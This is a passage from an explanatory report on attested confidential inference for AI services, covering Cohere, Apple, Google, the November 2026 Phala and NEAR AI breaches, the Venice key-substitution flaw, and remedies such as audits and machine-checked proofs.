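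The passport model has an advantage in an audit. A client of the law firm may ask a year later for evidence that the firm sent the contract only to a protected machine. If the vault ran on Intel hardware, the firm can produce a token that Intel signed and an outsider can verify. AMD hardware gives the firm the most direct check for itself, but the proxy signs the record with a key that exists only while the proxy is running. Cohere's *Compliance* acknowledges that a third party can't verify that record afterwards.

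The web application for managing vaults shows a green shield beside each encrypted model. Cohere warns customers not to rely on the shield, because nothing connects it to the machine that served a particular request.

### Whose policy and whose code

In both models, Cohere writes the policy that lists the approved measurements. It publishes each version in a public repository called Integritee, with a signature and an entry in Rekor, a public transparency log. On AMD machines, the proxy downloads new versions and installs them after verifying the signature. This prevents an attacker from substituting a false policy, but a customer who accepts every new version still relies on Cohere's judgment about which software to approve.

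The difference matters if a government wants the prompts. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* argues that the company has no plaintext to hand over, because the keys never leave the TEE and nothing is stored. That is true if the software behaves as Cohere describes, but a court could perhaps order Cohere to release a version that keeps copies. The new version would have different measurements, so Cohere would have to publish a new policy for it, and an observer could notice. A customer who compares each release with the source code before accepting it could refuse to send more prompts.

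Such a customer needs the source code. Kerner reported that, at the launch in September, Cohere planned to open the full serving stack so that independent auditors could confirm that it does not log or export data. Cohere's documentation now describes the vault image, the container policy and the inference workload as open source and reproducibly built. The signed releases in Integritee contain policies and measurements, which can't replace the code that produced them. An auditor can find out whether Cohere has kept its promise by trying to reproduce an approved measurement from public code.

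Some of the software will stay closed in any case. Cohere concedes that certain firmware and virtual devices from the hardware maker and the cloud company are not open to inspection. On AMD machines a layer from the cloud company does a lot of the work. These machines run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the processor's launch measurement covers only Azure's paravisor, the layer under the guest's operating system. The paravisor provides a virtual TPM, which records the kernel, the file system and the container policy. The evidence forms a chain:

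AMD's certificate → processor's report → paravisor and virtual TPM key → boot records → approved software

If the paravisor misreported what it had loaded, every later link would be wrong. The customer therefore trusts Microsoft's code here, even though Cohere counts the cloud provider as untrusted.

It is also unclear how the evidence identifies the model. Cohere states that any change to the model changes the measurements, but its list of checks doesn't include a hash of the weights, so the measurements presumably reflect the model through the container image or the configuration. Kang's audit found systems that passed verification with the wrong model, so this step is worth checking in the code.

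### The cost of confidential mode

Cohere calls the slowdown "modest" and gives no figures. It explains that the GPU computes at its normal speed, and that most of the cost comes from encrypting data between processor and GPU. If a request normally takes time C for computation and X for moving data, and encryption adds E, then

slowdown = E / (C + X)

E is usually small for a language model. A long contract takes up a few hundred kilobytes, and the summary is shorter. The weights are many gigabytes, but they cross the link only when the model loads. E rises if the model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory and the server has to keep moving parts of it in and out.

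Published measurements fit this account. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that confidential mode on an H100 reduced language model throughput by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. They also ran Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on CPUs alone, where Intel's TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%.

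Customers pay for a vault by the GPU-hour, and Govindassamy told Kerner that the encrypted tier cost no more than the standard one at launch. If Cohere's H100s lose the same 4% to 8% of throughput, a customer who keeps them fully busy pays about 4% to 9% more per token. For most users, the small selection of models is probably a bigger drawback than the slowdown.

### Provider and place

The hardware evidence does not identify Cohere. The law firm relies on its contract and the ordinary web certificate for the vault's address to know that it is dealing with Cohere. The signature on the policy shows who approved the software, but another company could in principle run the same approved image on its own machines.

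The evidence is a little more informative about the cloud. On the AMD path, the launch measurement has to match an approved version of Azure's paravisor, which is good evidence that Microsoft wrote that layer but weaker evidence that the machine is in a Microsoft building. Cohere's documentation does not name a cloud for the Intel path.

The AMD check also requires that no migration agent can move the VM to another host. The law firm can therefore expect the VM to stay on one machine, but it doesn't learn where that machine is, because none of the fields Cohere lists for the processor, GPU or policy gives a region.

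The customer chooses the region when creating the vault, and has only Cohere's word that the vault is there. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* lists standard vaults in the United States, the European Union and Canada, but encrypted ones only in the United States, with the other two "coming soon". For now, the firm in Hamburg must choose between a standard vault in the EU, where it relies on Cohere's promises about both privacy and location, and an encrypted vault in the United States, where it can check the software but its contract leaves Europe.

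### Who else offers or tests such services

Several smaller companies sell attested inference on GPUs. Phala's *Private Inference* page lists Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, Fortanix and Chutes among the services that its verifier can check. Tinfoil gives each model a dedicated GPU in confidential mode. Venice, a reseller, passes encrypted prompts to such providers. Meta introduced a related system for WhatsApp in 2025. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes it as a way to process messages without Meta being able to read them.

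The largest developers have started more recently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white papers on the subject, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) cites these as signs that the leading labs are adopting the approach. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing private inference with a small group of customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested hardware, which OpenAI's own engineers can't see into. OpenAI lists the feature as an alpha version and has not given a date for general release.

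OpenAI also wants to detect misuse in conversations that its staff can't read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a companion system called Private Safety Processing, which uses automated checks to look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem, while the customer receives the full alert. Code reviewers will have to work out how much information such a signal could carry out of the protected environment. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI already keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them.

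Anthropic announced a different arrangement for businesses in September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), customers' data stay in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated monitoring sends its alerts directly to them. This gives customers control over stored data but does not by itself let them verify which machine reads a prompt while the model is running.

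## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute: operators that build their own hardware

The signatures on Cohere's evidence come from companies that sell chips to anyone, so the evidence doesn't identify Cohere. Apple and Google each run a service for which they design most of the hardware, operate the servers and sign the evidence themselves. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for Apple Intelligence features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which serves features on its Pixel phones. Both services are for consumers, who can't be expected to install a proxy or compare hashes, so the device checks the evidence for them.

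Suppose a lawyer at the Hamburg firm asks her iPhone to summarize the contract in the Notes app. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's software and found that the phone sends summarization requests to PCC but handles proofreading on the device (*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026). The phone doesn't tell the user where a request runs, and it has no setting that restricts Apple Intelligence to local models.

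### How the phone chooses a server

PCC servers, which Apple calls nodes, use Apple's own processors. Each includes a Secure Enclave, the same separate security processor that guards keys in an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the path of a request:

1. The phone asks for servers, and a load balancer returns a small subset of nodes that are likely to be free.
2. The phone checks each node's certificate, which covers keys rooted in that node's Secure Enclave.
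3. It compares the node's attested measurements with a public log of PCC software releases.
4. It encrypts the request and makes the decryption key available only to the nodes that passed.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The load balancer sees little more than which model the phone wants, and can't decrypt the request.

Like other transparency logs, this one is append-only. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. For four releases a, b, c and d, the top of the tree is

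root = H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) )

To prove that a is in the log, the log's operator supplies H(b) and the hash of the right half, and the phone recomputes the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof requires only about 20 hashes. If Apple altered an old release in the log, the root would no longer match the roots researchers had saved.

The logged software limits what Apple's staff can do. Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so only metrics specified in advance can leave a node. The node also discards the encryption keys for its data volume at every restart. Because the attestation covers all code on the node, a phone can confirm that these restrictions apply by checking that the measurements are in the log, provided that the hardware reports the measurements correctly and the software works as Apple describes.

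### Hiding who is asking

The request reaches Apple through a relay that another company runs. That company can see the phone's IP address but can't read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address. A speaker at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2025) identified the relay company as Cloudflare. Dittmar and colleagues point out that the separation holds only as long as Apple and the relay operator don't exchange address information.

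Apple still needs to know that a request comes from an eligible device. It uses RSA blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. Let (e, N) be the server's public key and d its secret exponent. The device takes a token m, multiplies it by a random number r raised to the power e, and sends the result for signing:

(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r (mod N)

The device divides by r and keeps mᵈ, a valid signature on m that the server has never seen. When the device later presents it, Apple can verify the signature but can't link it to the device that asked for it. Apple does this twice. The device first gets a long-lived token, then exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens, one for each request.

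Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who has broken into one node from steering a particular person's requests there, a defense it calls target diffusion. If a phone encrypts each request to, say, 10 nodes out of 10,000 and the load balancer spreads requests evenly, one compromised node can decrypt about 0.1% of them, and the attacker can't choose whose. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put the compromised node in every set of 10, so Apple designed the selection so that outsiders can test it statistically for bias.

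Dittmar and colleagues sent PCC more than 40,000 requests, some with altered tokens. They found that Apple's devices follow the published protocol but its servers skip some of the documented checks. Apple's gateway accepted the same "one-time" token two to five times. Nodes accepted a long-lived token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros, even though Apple's published source code includes a check for this. Each one-time token also carries a value that lets the node processing a request link it to the long-lived token. A compromised node could therefore tell that two requests came from the same device, though the tokens wouldn't show whose device it was. None of this breaks the prompt's encryption. In response, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

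### Inspection before certification

Unlike Intel, which sells the processors it certifies, Apple keeps its PCC nodes and inspects each one before certifying it. At the factory, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again against independent records while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple then issues the certificate, and phones do not send data to a node without one.

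A PCC certificate shows that Apple admitted this particular machine to its fleet, so the law firm can use the certificate to check who operates the machine.

The accounting firm EY (2026) examined Apple's certification process for the year to April 30, 2026, and concluded that the controls were effective. A node has to pass five checks, and Apple can issue certificates only when staff from three separate teams take part. The signing keys are in offline hardware, and the procedure includes a check that this hardware has issued no other certificates. EY did not assess Apple's AI services. It wrote the report for Apple, members of Apple's research device program and Apple's business customers, and tells everyone else not to rely on it, so the lawyer can't treat it as a guarantee.

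According to EY's report, Apple uses shared facilities as well as its own data centers, and Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide the physical security at the shared ones. The certificate identifies Apple as the operator but doesn't show who controls physical access to the server. EY did not test the three companies' controls, though Apple reviews their audit reports every year.

### Google's Private AI Compute

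Google's *Private AI Compute* announcement describes "one integrated Google tech stack". The models run on Google's own AI processors, called TPUs, but the servers that handle requests before they reach a model are confidential VMs on AMD hardware. Google says its TPU platform offers protection comparable to that of a typical TEE. Administrators can't open a shell on it, and it runs only attested software.

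According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), requests also pass through relays run by other companies, and phones present anonymous tokens. The main difference from PCC is in who evaluates the evidence:

key in Google's Titan security chip → Google's internal check of the server → secret key for the server → the phone's check of that key

A Google service compares the server with reference values that Google keeps internally. If the server passes, it receives a secret key, and phones communicate only with servers that can prove they have it. This resembles the passport model on Cohere's Intel machines, except that Google issues the passports to its own servers. The phone communicates directly only with a front-end server. It relies on the servers to attest to one another for everything behind that, including the TPU that processes the prompt.

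Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a public ledger before the programs handle traffic. Apple promises to publish the complete software images as well, so that researchers can examine what the programs do. At launch, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

Google offered an outside review by the security consultancy NCC Group, which had access to source code. The Hacker News (2025) dates the work from April to September 2025. The review began with the architecture, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a second phase on selected components, including the relay and the front-end server.

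The most notable finding was a timing weakness in the relay that, under particular conditions, could let an attacker work out which user had sent a request. NCC Group (2025) rated the exploitability as low. Google also considers the risk low, because the traffic of many simultaneous users makes it hard to match a query to a person. NCC Group found that an attacker could block legitimate users at the relay, and it reported three problems in the attestation mechanism. Google was still working on fixes when the review came out in November 2025.

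NCC Group considered the coverage of its review reasonable overall but limited for several components, including the attestation and encryption between the front-end servers and the models. That is the part of the path that a phone cannot verify itself, so it has to trust the servers.

### Where Apple's Gemini-based features run

Apple's newest models use technology from Google's Gemini family and run in three places, including the device, for smaller models, and Google's cloud. AppleInsider relayed a report by The Information that some models would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* confirmed this on June 8, 2026, for "the most demanding tasks", such as complex reasoning and operating other software.

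The Ars Technica article *Apple says its AI is still private* reports Apple's account of where its cloud models run. The general model, AFM 3 Cloud, and the image generator, ADM 3 Cloud, run on Apple's servers with Apple's chips. Only the most advanced model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA hardware that Google owns. The Next Web (2026) reported less precisely that the rebuilt Siri runs on a model with 1.2 trillion parameters in Google Cloud, although the same article later describes the three tiers. Apple's announcement gives no model size.

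Apple software chief Craig Federighi and other executives told reporters that Siri doesn't use the model infrastructure that serves Google's own customers, according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*. The published designs support this, because they list different hardware. Private AI Compute uses TPUs and AMD processors, while *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's platform for Apple as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chip.

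Apple says its requirements for PCC are the same in Google's data centers. Its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple will publish all the binaries. The hardware evidence must differ because these machines have no Secure Enclave. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors (a root of trust is the hardware key where a chain of signatures starts).

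Unlike the usual TDX arrangement, Apple's includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base and applies Apple's transparency rules to them. Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack for this purpose. The user has to trust more code, but outsiders can inspect that code, and it offers some protection against side-channel attacks from the host.

Apple said in June that PCC on Google Cloud would move "gradually" toward its full set of protections during a summer preview, so requests from the first weeks may have had weaker protection than the complete design provides. Apple also promised a fuller technical account in its security guide later in the year.

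### Can outsiders check a company that signs for itself?

The post *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, presents PCC as a model for others because the user's device, not Apple, decides whether a node is acceptable. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits considered the design far better than many existing ones but objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The paper *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an alternative on standard hardware, calls Apple's guarantees questionable because the operator and the root of trust are "essentially the same party".

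The objection is sound as far as the hardware goes. A cloud company that wants to read prompts inside a TDX machine has to defeat Intel's chip or get Intel's help. Apple and Google would need no outside help to forge evidence about machines whose keys they certify themselves. How likely they would be to get caught depends on what they did:

| What the company might do | How it could come to light at Apple | How it could come to light at Google |
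|---|---|---|
| Run software that is not in the public log | Phones refuse the node | Google's internal check should refuse the server, but phones see only the resulting key |
| Approve a release that copies prompts | Researchers analyze the published image | An auditor with access to the code finds it |
| Certify a rigged machine that reports an approved release | An employee, the outside observer or an auditor notices | An employee or an auditor notices |
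| Weaken the check on the phone | Researchers analyze the phone's software | Researchers analyze the phone's software |

The log is most useful against unlisted software, but even then the phone checks it using a program that Apple writes. Unmitigated Risk is therefore right that the decision takes place on the phone, but Apple still determines how it is made. Researchers can examine the program, as Dittmar and colleagues did.

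A release that copied prompts would be harder to spot. Apple can take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image, so phones may send prompts to software that no outsider has seen. Researchers can run the published images in a simulated node on a Mac, but Apple releases only part of the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the builds. They have to work from compiled programs without the labels that would make them readable. The missing signature check also shows that reading the published source isn't enough to know what the servers do.

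The log doesn't protect against a rigged machine. Apple could certify a key that it holds outside any Secure Enclave and use it to sign a report containing the measurements of an honest release. Every check on the phone would pass. Target diffusion wouldn't help much, since Apple also runs the load balancer. The obstacles are the certification procedure, which involves three teams and an outside observer, and the risk that someone involved would reveal the scheme. These safeguards are good against a dishonest employee but weaker against a decision by the whole company or a secret government order.

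PCC may resist forgery better in Google's data centers than in Apple's own, because a forger there would have to defeat or enlist at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. But it is less simple to say who operates the machine, because Apple controls the software while Google has the hardware.

Neither system proves which country a request was processed in. EY says Apple's shared facilities are "around the world", and Google describes its serving infrastructure as globally distributed. Apple must know where each node is, but it doesn't list location among the things a phone checks. Andrea Pepper, a specialist in managing Apple devices, includes the lack of location guarantees among the gaps that matter to companies. In the forum thread *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked Apple what evidence shows where it processed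 a given request, and whether an app can keep requests in one region. Apple didn't answer either question in its June announcement. Even if Apple wrote a region into the certificate, that would be its own statement, unlike the independent data-center signature that Rezabek and colleagues propose. The lawyer in Hamburg can be fairly confident that her summary came from a machine in Apple's fleet, but she can't show her client that the contract stayed in the EU.

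## The November 2026 breaches at Phala and NEAR AI: attested machines that leaked prompts

In November 2026, attackers gained the ability to read customers' requests at Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell attested inference. Unlike Apple and Google, neither company makes its own hardware, so their attestation evidence comes from chip makers such as Intel and NVIDIA. The hardware worked as designed in both cases. Phala had left a production server in a mode that bypassed its protections, and at NEAR AI the attacker exploited a flaw in the software running inside the TEE.

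### Phala: a server in developer mode

Phala runs models only inside TEEs and offers attestation as evidence that it keeps its promise of zero data retention. Miller, drawing on Phala's incident report, identifies two faults behind the breach. The monitoring dashboard that the intruder broke into was outside the TEE's protection, and the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Such a mode lets developers test software without satisfying every security check, and a server running in it should never handle customers' prompts.

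The attack needed both faults. In normal operation, the TEE should have kept prompts unreadable even to someone who had broken into the systems around it.

The Dragos study revealed the theft, and Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after November 11. If the law firm in Hamburg had used Phala through OpenRouter, it would have sent an ordinary request to the gateway and had no attestation of its own to check.

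People who did examine Phala's attestations had already found development software. Miller maintains a public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, which tests attested services every day. In May 2026 it reported that every Phala model on the gateway RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system. That version allowed remote login, and a script installed the operator's login key when the machine started. Anyone who logs in as administrator can read the prompts inside the TEE. The registry gave Phala its lowest rating, Stage 0, and noted that the production version of the same system would prevent this access.

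In August, Bednar (2026) reported in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that another Phala machine, a gateway that handles requests from the reseller Venice, was running a development version. The gateway also assembled its code at startup, so the attestation did not record exactly which program ran. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had separately told Phala's developers that production traffic was passing through software left in bypass mode. These reports describe similar faults, but it is unclear whether any of them concerned the server that the attacker later reached.

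Phala had also dealt with a June attack on Phala Cloud, where customers run their own programs in confidential VMs. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), a flaw in an API let an attacker add a malicious startup script to some customers' VMs. The script may have read decrypted environment variables, settings where programs often keep passwords. Phala told affected customers to replace the VMs and change their secrets.

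If the measurements covered the startup script, as they did for the models in Miller's registry, the attack should have changed them. A client that accepted only the old values would then have rejected the altered machine.

### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the TEE

NEAR AI's servers use SGLang, an open-source program that loads a model and answers requests. SGLang has administrative functions that an operator should protect with a password, but NEAR AI's configurations never set one. NEAR AI relied on a proxy to block outside requests to these functions. Between November 6 and 8, according to Miller, an attacker used a flaw in the proxy to reach one of these functions and ran malicious code.

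Encrypting a prompt to a key inside the TEE gives no protection against this attacker, whose code was also running inside the TEE. The model can't work on encrypted text, so software in the TEE decrypts the prompt first.

The attestation would not have revealed the intrusion either. A measurement is a hash of the program taken when it loads, so an attacker who takes over the running program doesn't change the hash. If the law firm had verified this server on November 8, every check could have passed, and the firm would have encrypted its contract to a machine an intruder controlled.

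NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have observed requests on the server that day, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also moved from that server to other parts of the company's infrastructure:

| What the attacker reached | What was there |
|---|---|
| One inference server, inside the TEE | Requests being processed on November 8 |
| An internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already deprecated | Names and email addresses of about 100 users, with plan and balance details for some |
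| 18 AI agents on an older deployment outside the TEE | Chat history, settings and logs |
| Logs | API keys of two cloud customers |

A TEE protects a confidential VM from its host, but it doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the software inside the VM from using any access that software has to the company's other systems.

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had read stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It fixed the flaw on all its inference servers, replaced its credentials and reported the problem to the SGLang project. It also contacted the users whose account details or agents the attacker had reached.

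People whose prompts passed through the server may know less, since NEAR AI had not said whether it had contacted them, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). The browser maker Brave runs some chats with its assistant, Leo, on NEAR AI's protected machines, using the model GLM 5.3 Flash. NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats. The configuration file that Miller cites as evidence of the missing password is for the same model, but that doesn't show that the attacker reached a server running it.

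### Venice: an answer key outside the encryption

Venice resells attested inference from providers that include Phala and NEAR AI. In its encrypted mode, the customer's software encrypts each prompt to a public key belonging to the TEE. The TEE needs another public key to encrypt the answer, so the customer's software creates a key pair for the session and sends the public half with the request. Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models* shows that this key travels in a request header, separate from the encrypted messages. If T is the TEE's public key and C is the customer's, the exchange looks like this:

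request: Enc(T, prompt), C

answer: Enc(C, summary)

Nothing ties C to the encrypted prompt. In November, a security researcher called KTibow reported that this undermines Venice's claims. Venice's server rewrites the header on every request, so an insider or intruder there could substitute another key and read the answers. For the law firm, a summary of the contract may be as sensitive as the contract itself. KTibow also warned that the same attacker could get the model to repeat the earlier conversation, exposing the prompts too. Miller describes the weakness but reports no case of anyone exploiting it.

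The fix is to make the key that encrypts the answer depend on something that only the customer and the TEE know. OHTTP, the standard that Cohere uses, does this by deriving the key from the same secret that protects the request. Venice's format came from NEAR AI, and Phala still supports it as an older option.

Venice's simpler TEE mode offers less protection, because prompts reach Venice as plain text before they go to the protected machine. This is easy to miss because the documentation's example for this mode uses a model whose name begins with "e2ee", for end-to-end encryption. Even for the encrypted mode, the sample code accepts a field in which Venice's server reports that verification succeeded. Venice recommends that customers check the raw evidence themselves in production, but a developer who copied the sample unchanged would be relying on Venice's report.

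### What the volunteers caught and missed

Volunteers had reviewed the code with the answer-key flaw four times since March without noticing it. Miller did one of the reviews, and Bednar, who had written a program for using Venice's encrypted mode, did two. Bednar did find other problems, including that the Phala gateway recorded its checks of the next machine but continued even if they failed, and that the attested claims did not cover the model's weights or serving software.

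Four reviews sound reassuring if each has an independent chance of finding a flaw. If each reviewer misses it half the time, all four miss it only about 6% of the time. But people who use the same methods and read one another's work can share a blind spot. Let s be the chance that they do, m the chance that a reviewer misses the flaw otherwise, and n the number of reviewers. Then

P(all miss) = s + (1 − s) mⁿ

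With illustrative values of s = 0.3 and m = 0.5, four reviewers all miss the flaw about 34% of the time, and adding more reviewers cannot bring that below 30%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents, uses a related model and acknowledges that nobody can yet estimate the rates it needs. It may be relevant that KTibow came to examine Venice in a different way, through a series of posts tracing which companies serve the models that others resell.

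Volunteers came closer to finding the attack at NEAR AI. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September it added that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. According to Miller, teemoon missed that one of the functions could run code and that the proxy had a flaw. The company has since written that its audits "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack.

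The lack of a password had thus been public knowledge for about two months before the breach. Setting one would have taken NEAR AI little effort and should have stopped the attack, even with the flaw in the proxy.

### The six-system audit

In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, a research group led by Daniel Kang audited six TEE-based inference systems to see whether the faults at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice were part of a wider pattern or just the mistakes of a few small companies. According to Kang's summary, the audit found nine recurring classes of failure. In each of his three examples, verification could pass without showing that the service had performed the computation the user approved.

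The first example is a model mismatch, which can go unnoticed when nothing in the evidence identifies the weights. The law firm might pay for a large model that it has tested on its own contracts and get a smaller one. On May 5, 2026, a strict client described in *Is private inference real yet?* requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI and detected that it had received Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The switch may have had an innocent reason, such as the older model's retirement, but the service gave no notice of it.

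Kang's second example is unchecked generation settings, such as how long an answer may be and how much chance affects the choice of words. If the evidence doesn't cover these settings, a provider could run the model the law firm approved but lower the length limit to save money. The firm might then get a summary that leaves out the last clauses of the contract.

The third is a lack of evidence that the processor and the GPU took part in the same inference, which allows the two-machine deception described for Cohere's service.

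Kang adds that an approved program can return the correct answer and also write the prompt to a log on the unprotected host, which is a more direct privacy problem.

### False comfort or useful evidence?

Critics of attested inference can argue that it made customers feel safer than they were. People choose such a service because they have sensitive data to send, so a failure there may do more harm than one at a provider that promises less. Bednar found that Venice's attestation proved a narrower claim than "private inference" suggests, and KTibow put Venice's "end to end encryption" in quotation marks.

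Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed, even though TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of the tokens that pass through the gateway. This is weak evidence that TEE providers are less secure than others, because it is a single case in a very small sample and small companies may have weaker security whether or not they use TEEs.

Miller replies that a TEE helps only if the provider uses it, and that a properly used one should have stopped the theft at Phala. He also points out that problems get reported, usually by volunteers using open code and attestation evidence. An ordinary provider publishes neither, so nobody outside Fireworks, for example, could have learned from a signed report that it was keeping Notion's transcripts.

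This defense is convincing for Phala, where outsiders had found development software months before the breach. It is weaker for NEAR AI, where the attacker could see prompts that customers had sent in confidential mode. Miller writes that the TEE did its job there, which is true of the hardware, but NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

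A good rating in Miller's own registry could be weak evidence that a service was secure. In May, the registry listed NEAR AI at Stage 1, above Phala, for customers who used a strict client. The rating mainly measured whether the operator could secretly change or bypass the attested software, not whether an outsider could break in. Of the 22 entries in the registry's table of automated checks, only Venice's encrypted GLM-5 passed overall, and Venice's format contained the answer-key flaw. Several other entries failed only because the service could not be reached. The registry included a warning that a pass was necessary but not sufficient.

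Attestation still left customers better off than a promise alone would have, but only if they or someone they trusted read the evidence and acted on it. Most of Phala's customers reached it through a gateway that kept sending it traffic until November 11, so the warnings did not help them.

### Remedies

Four remedies would have helped to different degrees:

| Remedy | Phala | NEAR AI | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
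| Clients that refuse unapproved servers | Yes, if the bypass mode showed in the measurements | No, because the flaw was in approved software | No, because the attestation was genuine |
| Professional audits | Only if the auditors examined the live settings | Probably, since volunteers had already found the missing password | Probably, with a review of the encryption |
| Public logs of deployed software | Could show afterwards when the server was unsafe | Gave reviewers the chance to warn | No |
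| Proofs of data handling | Only if clients insisted on the proved program | Yes, if the proof covered the whole service | Yes, if the proof covered where answers go |

*Is private inference real yet?* describes a strict client for the Hermes AI agent. The client keeps a list of approved hashes for each model's software and operating system. When NEAR AI deploys something new, the client refuses to connect until someone reviews the change and adds the new hash. In November, the client would have accepted the vulnerable software, then refused the repaired version until a reviewer approved it. A strict client therefore needs reviewers who respond quickly and a way to withdraw approval from software later found to be unsafe.

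The client's checks can also be faulty. In May, Phala's verification library read the verdicts issued by NVIDIA and Intel without checking their signatures, so a forged verdict could have passed. Miller's registry used the same library and had the same weakness.

Professional auditors have more time and access than volunteers. Meta had the security firm Trail of Bits review WhatsApp's attested inference system before launching it. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch, and explained why it left the other eight, all minor, unfixed.

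Several of these issues would have let an attacker compromise a system that still passed attestation. WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, and an insider could have used them to run code that copied messages. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, so a hostile host could have used false tables to gain access to protected memory. The client relied on the firmware to report its own security updates, although AMD's certificate contains a value that compromised firmware can't forge. The attestation included no fresh value from the client, so an attacker who had broken into one TEE could have kept using its old report.

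Trail of Bits regards these as implementation mistakes, not fundamental flaws in TEEs, and expects other companies to repeat them. Tests that deliberately made a component misbehave would have caught many of them. ExpressVPN also commissioned a review of its AI service, which uses enclaves too. Cure53 (2026) noted, among other things, that the service lacked forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a long-term key can decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

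By contrast, Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice's encrypted mode. In 2025, the firm zkSecurity examined dstack, the open-source framework they run on. An audit of the framework would not cover a password missing from NEAR AI's configuration or a server that Phala later left in the wrong mode. Auditors would have to check each live deployment, and check it again when it changed. Paying outsiders to report flaws would be another way to get such scrutiny, but none of the providers Miller knows of does so for this software.

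Public logs make repeated review easier. NEAR AI records changes to its approved software configurations on a public blockchain, and teemoon could review each release because the images were available. After a breach, such records also help investigators work out what was running on a given day. But a list of software images would not show that an operator had switched on a bypass mode through an unrecorded setting, or that an attacker had taken over a program in memory.

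Machine-checked proofs could find flaws that every reviewer has missed, because a proof covers all the ways a program can behave within a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings. An audit examines only some of those behaviors. Kang presents two experimental systems under the name Confine.

The first, Verity, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its proof covers both the model's computation and the delivery of the answer. A successful response may depend only on the current request and the approved model. If A(q, h) is the answer to request q after the server has processed an earlier history h, then for any two histories

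A(q, h) = A(q, h′)

This rules out a kind of leak that ordinary memory protection can miss. If the server reuses its cache of intermediate results without clearing it properly, parts of one customer's medical record could affect the next customer's answer, even though the program reads only memory it is allowed to read. Verity also proves that the answer returns through the encrypted channel of the client that made the request, which Venice's format did not prove.

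The second system, Bastion, starts from llama2.c, an existing compact inference program written in C. Kang's group and the company Intrinsic Technologies proved that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. The program therefore can't keep a hidden log of prompts on disk. The proof holds for any weights with the layout of Llama 2 7B, so a law firm could fine-tune the model without a new proof. The proof doesn't show that the answers are correct, and whatever program reads from the private channel needs its own checks.

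Both systems are very different from what Phala and NEAR AI run. In May, both companies' services offered a model with 120 billion parameters, 200 times as many as Verity's. The serving software is probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the model. SGLang handles many customers' requests at once on GPUs and has the kind of administrative functions the attacker used, whereas llama2.c is small enough for one person to read. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* concluded in September that verifiable inference was not ready for production with the largest models.

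Confine's guarantees also hold only under stated assumptions. The proofs cover the approved software, but the client still needs a truthful attestation that this software is running and that the encryption key belongs to it. A client that skipped this check could send its prompt to a server in bypass mode, running a program that the proofs don't cover.

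## Attested connections that reach the wrong machine

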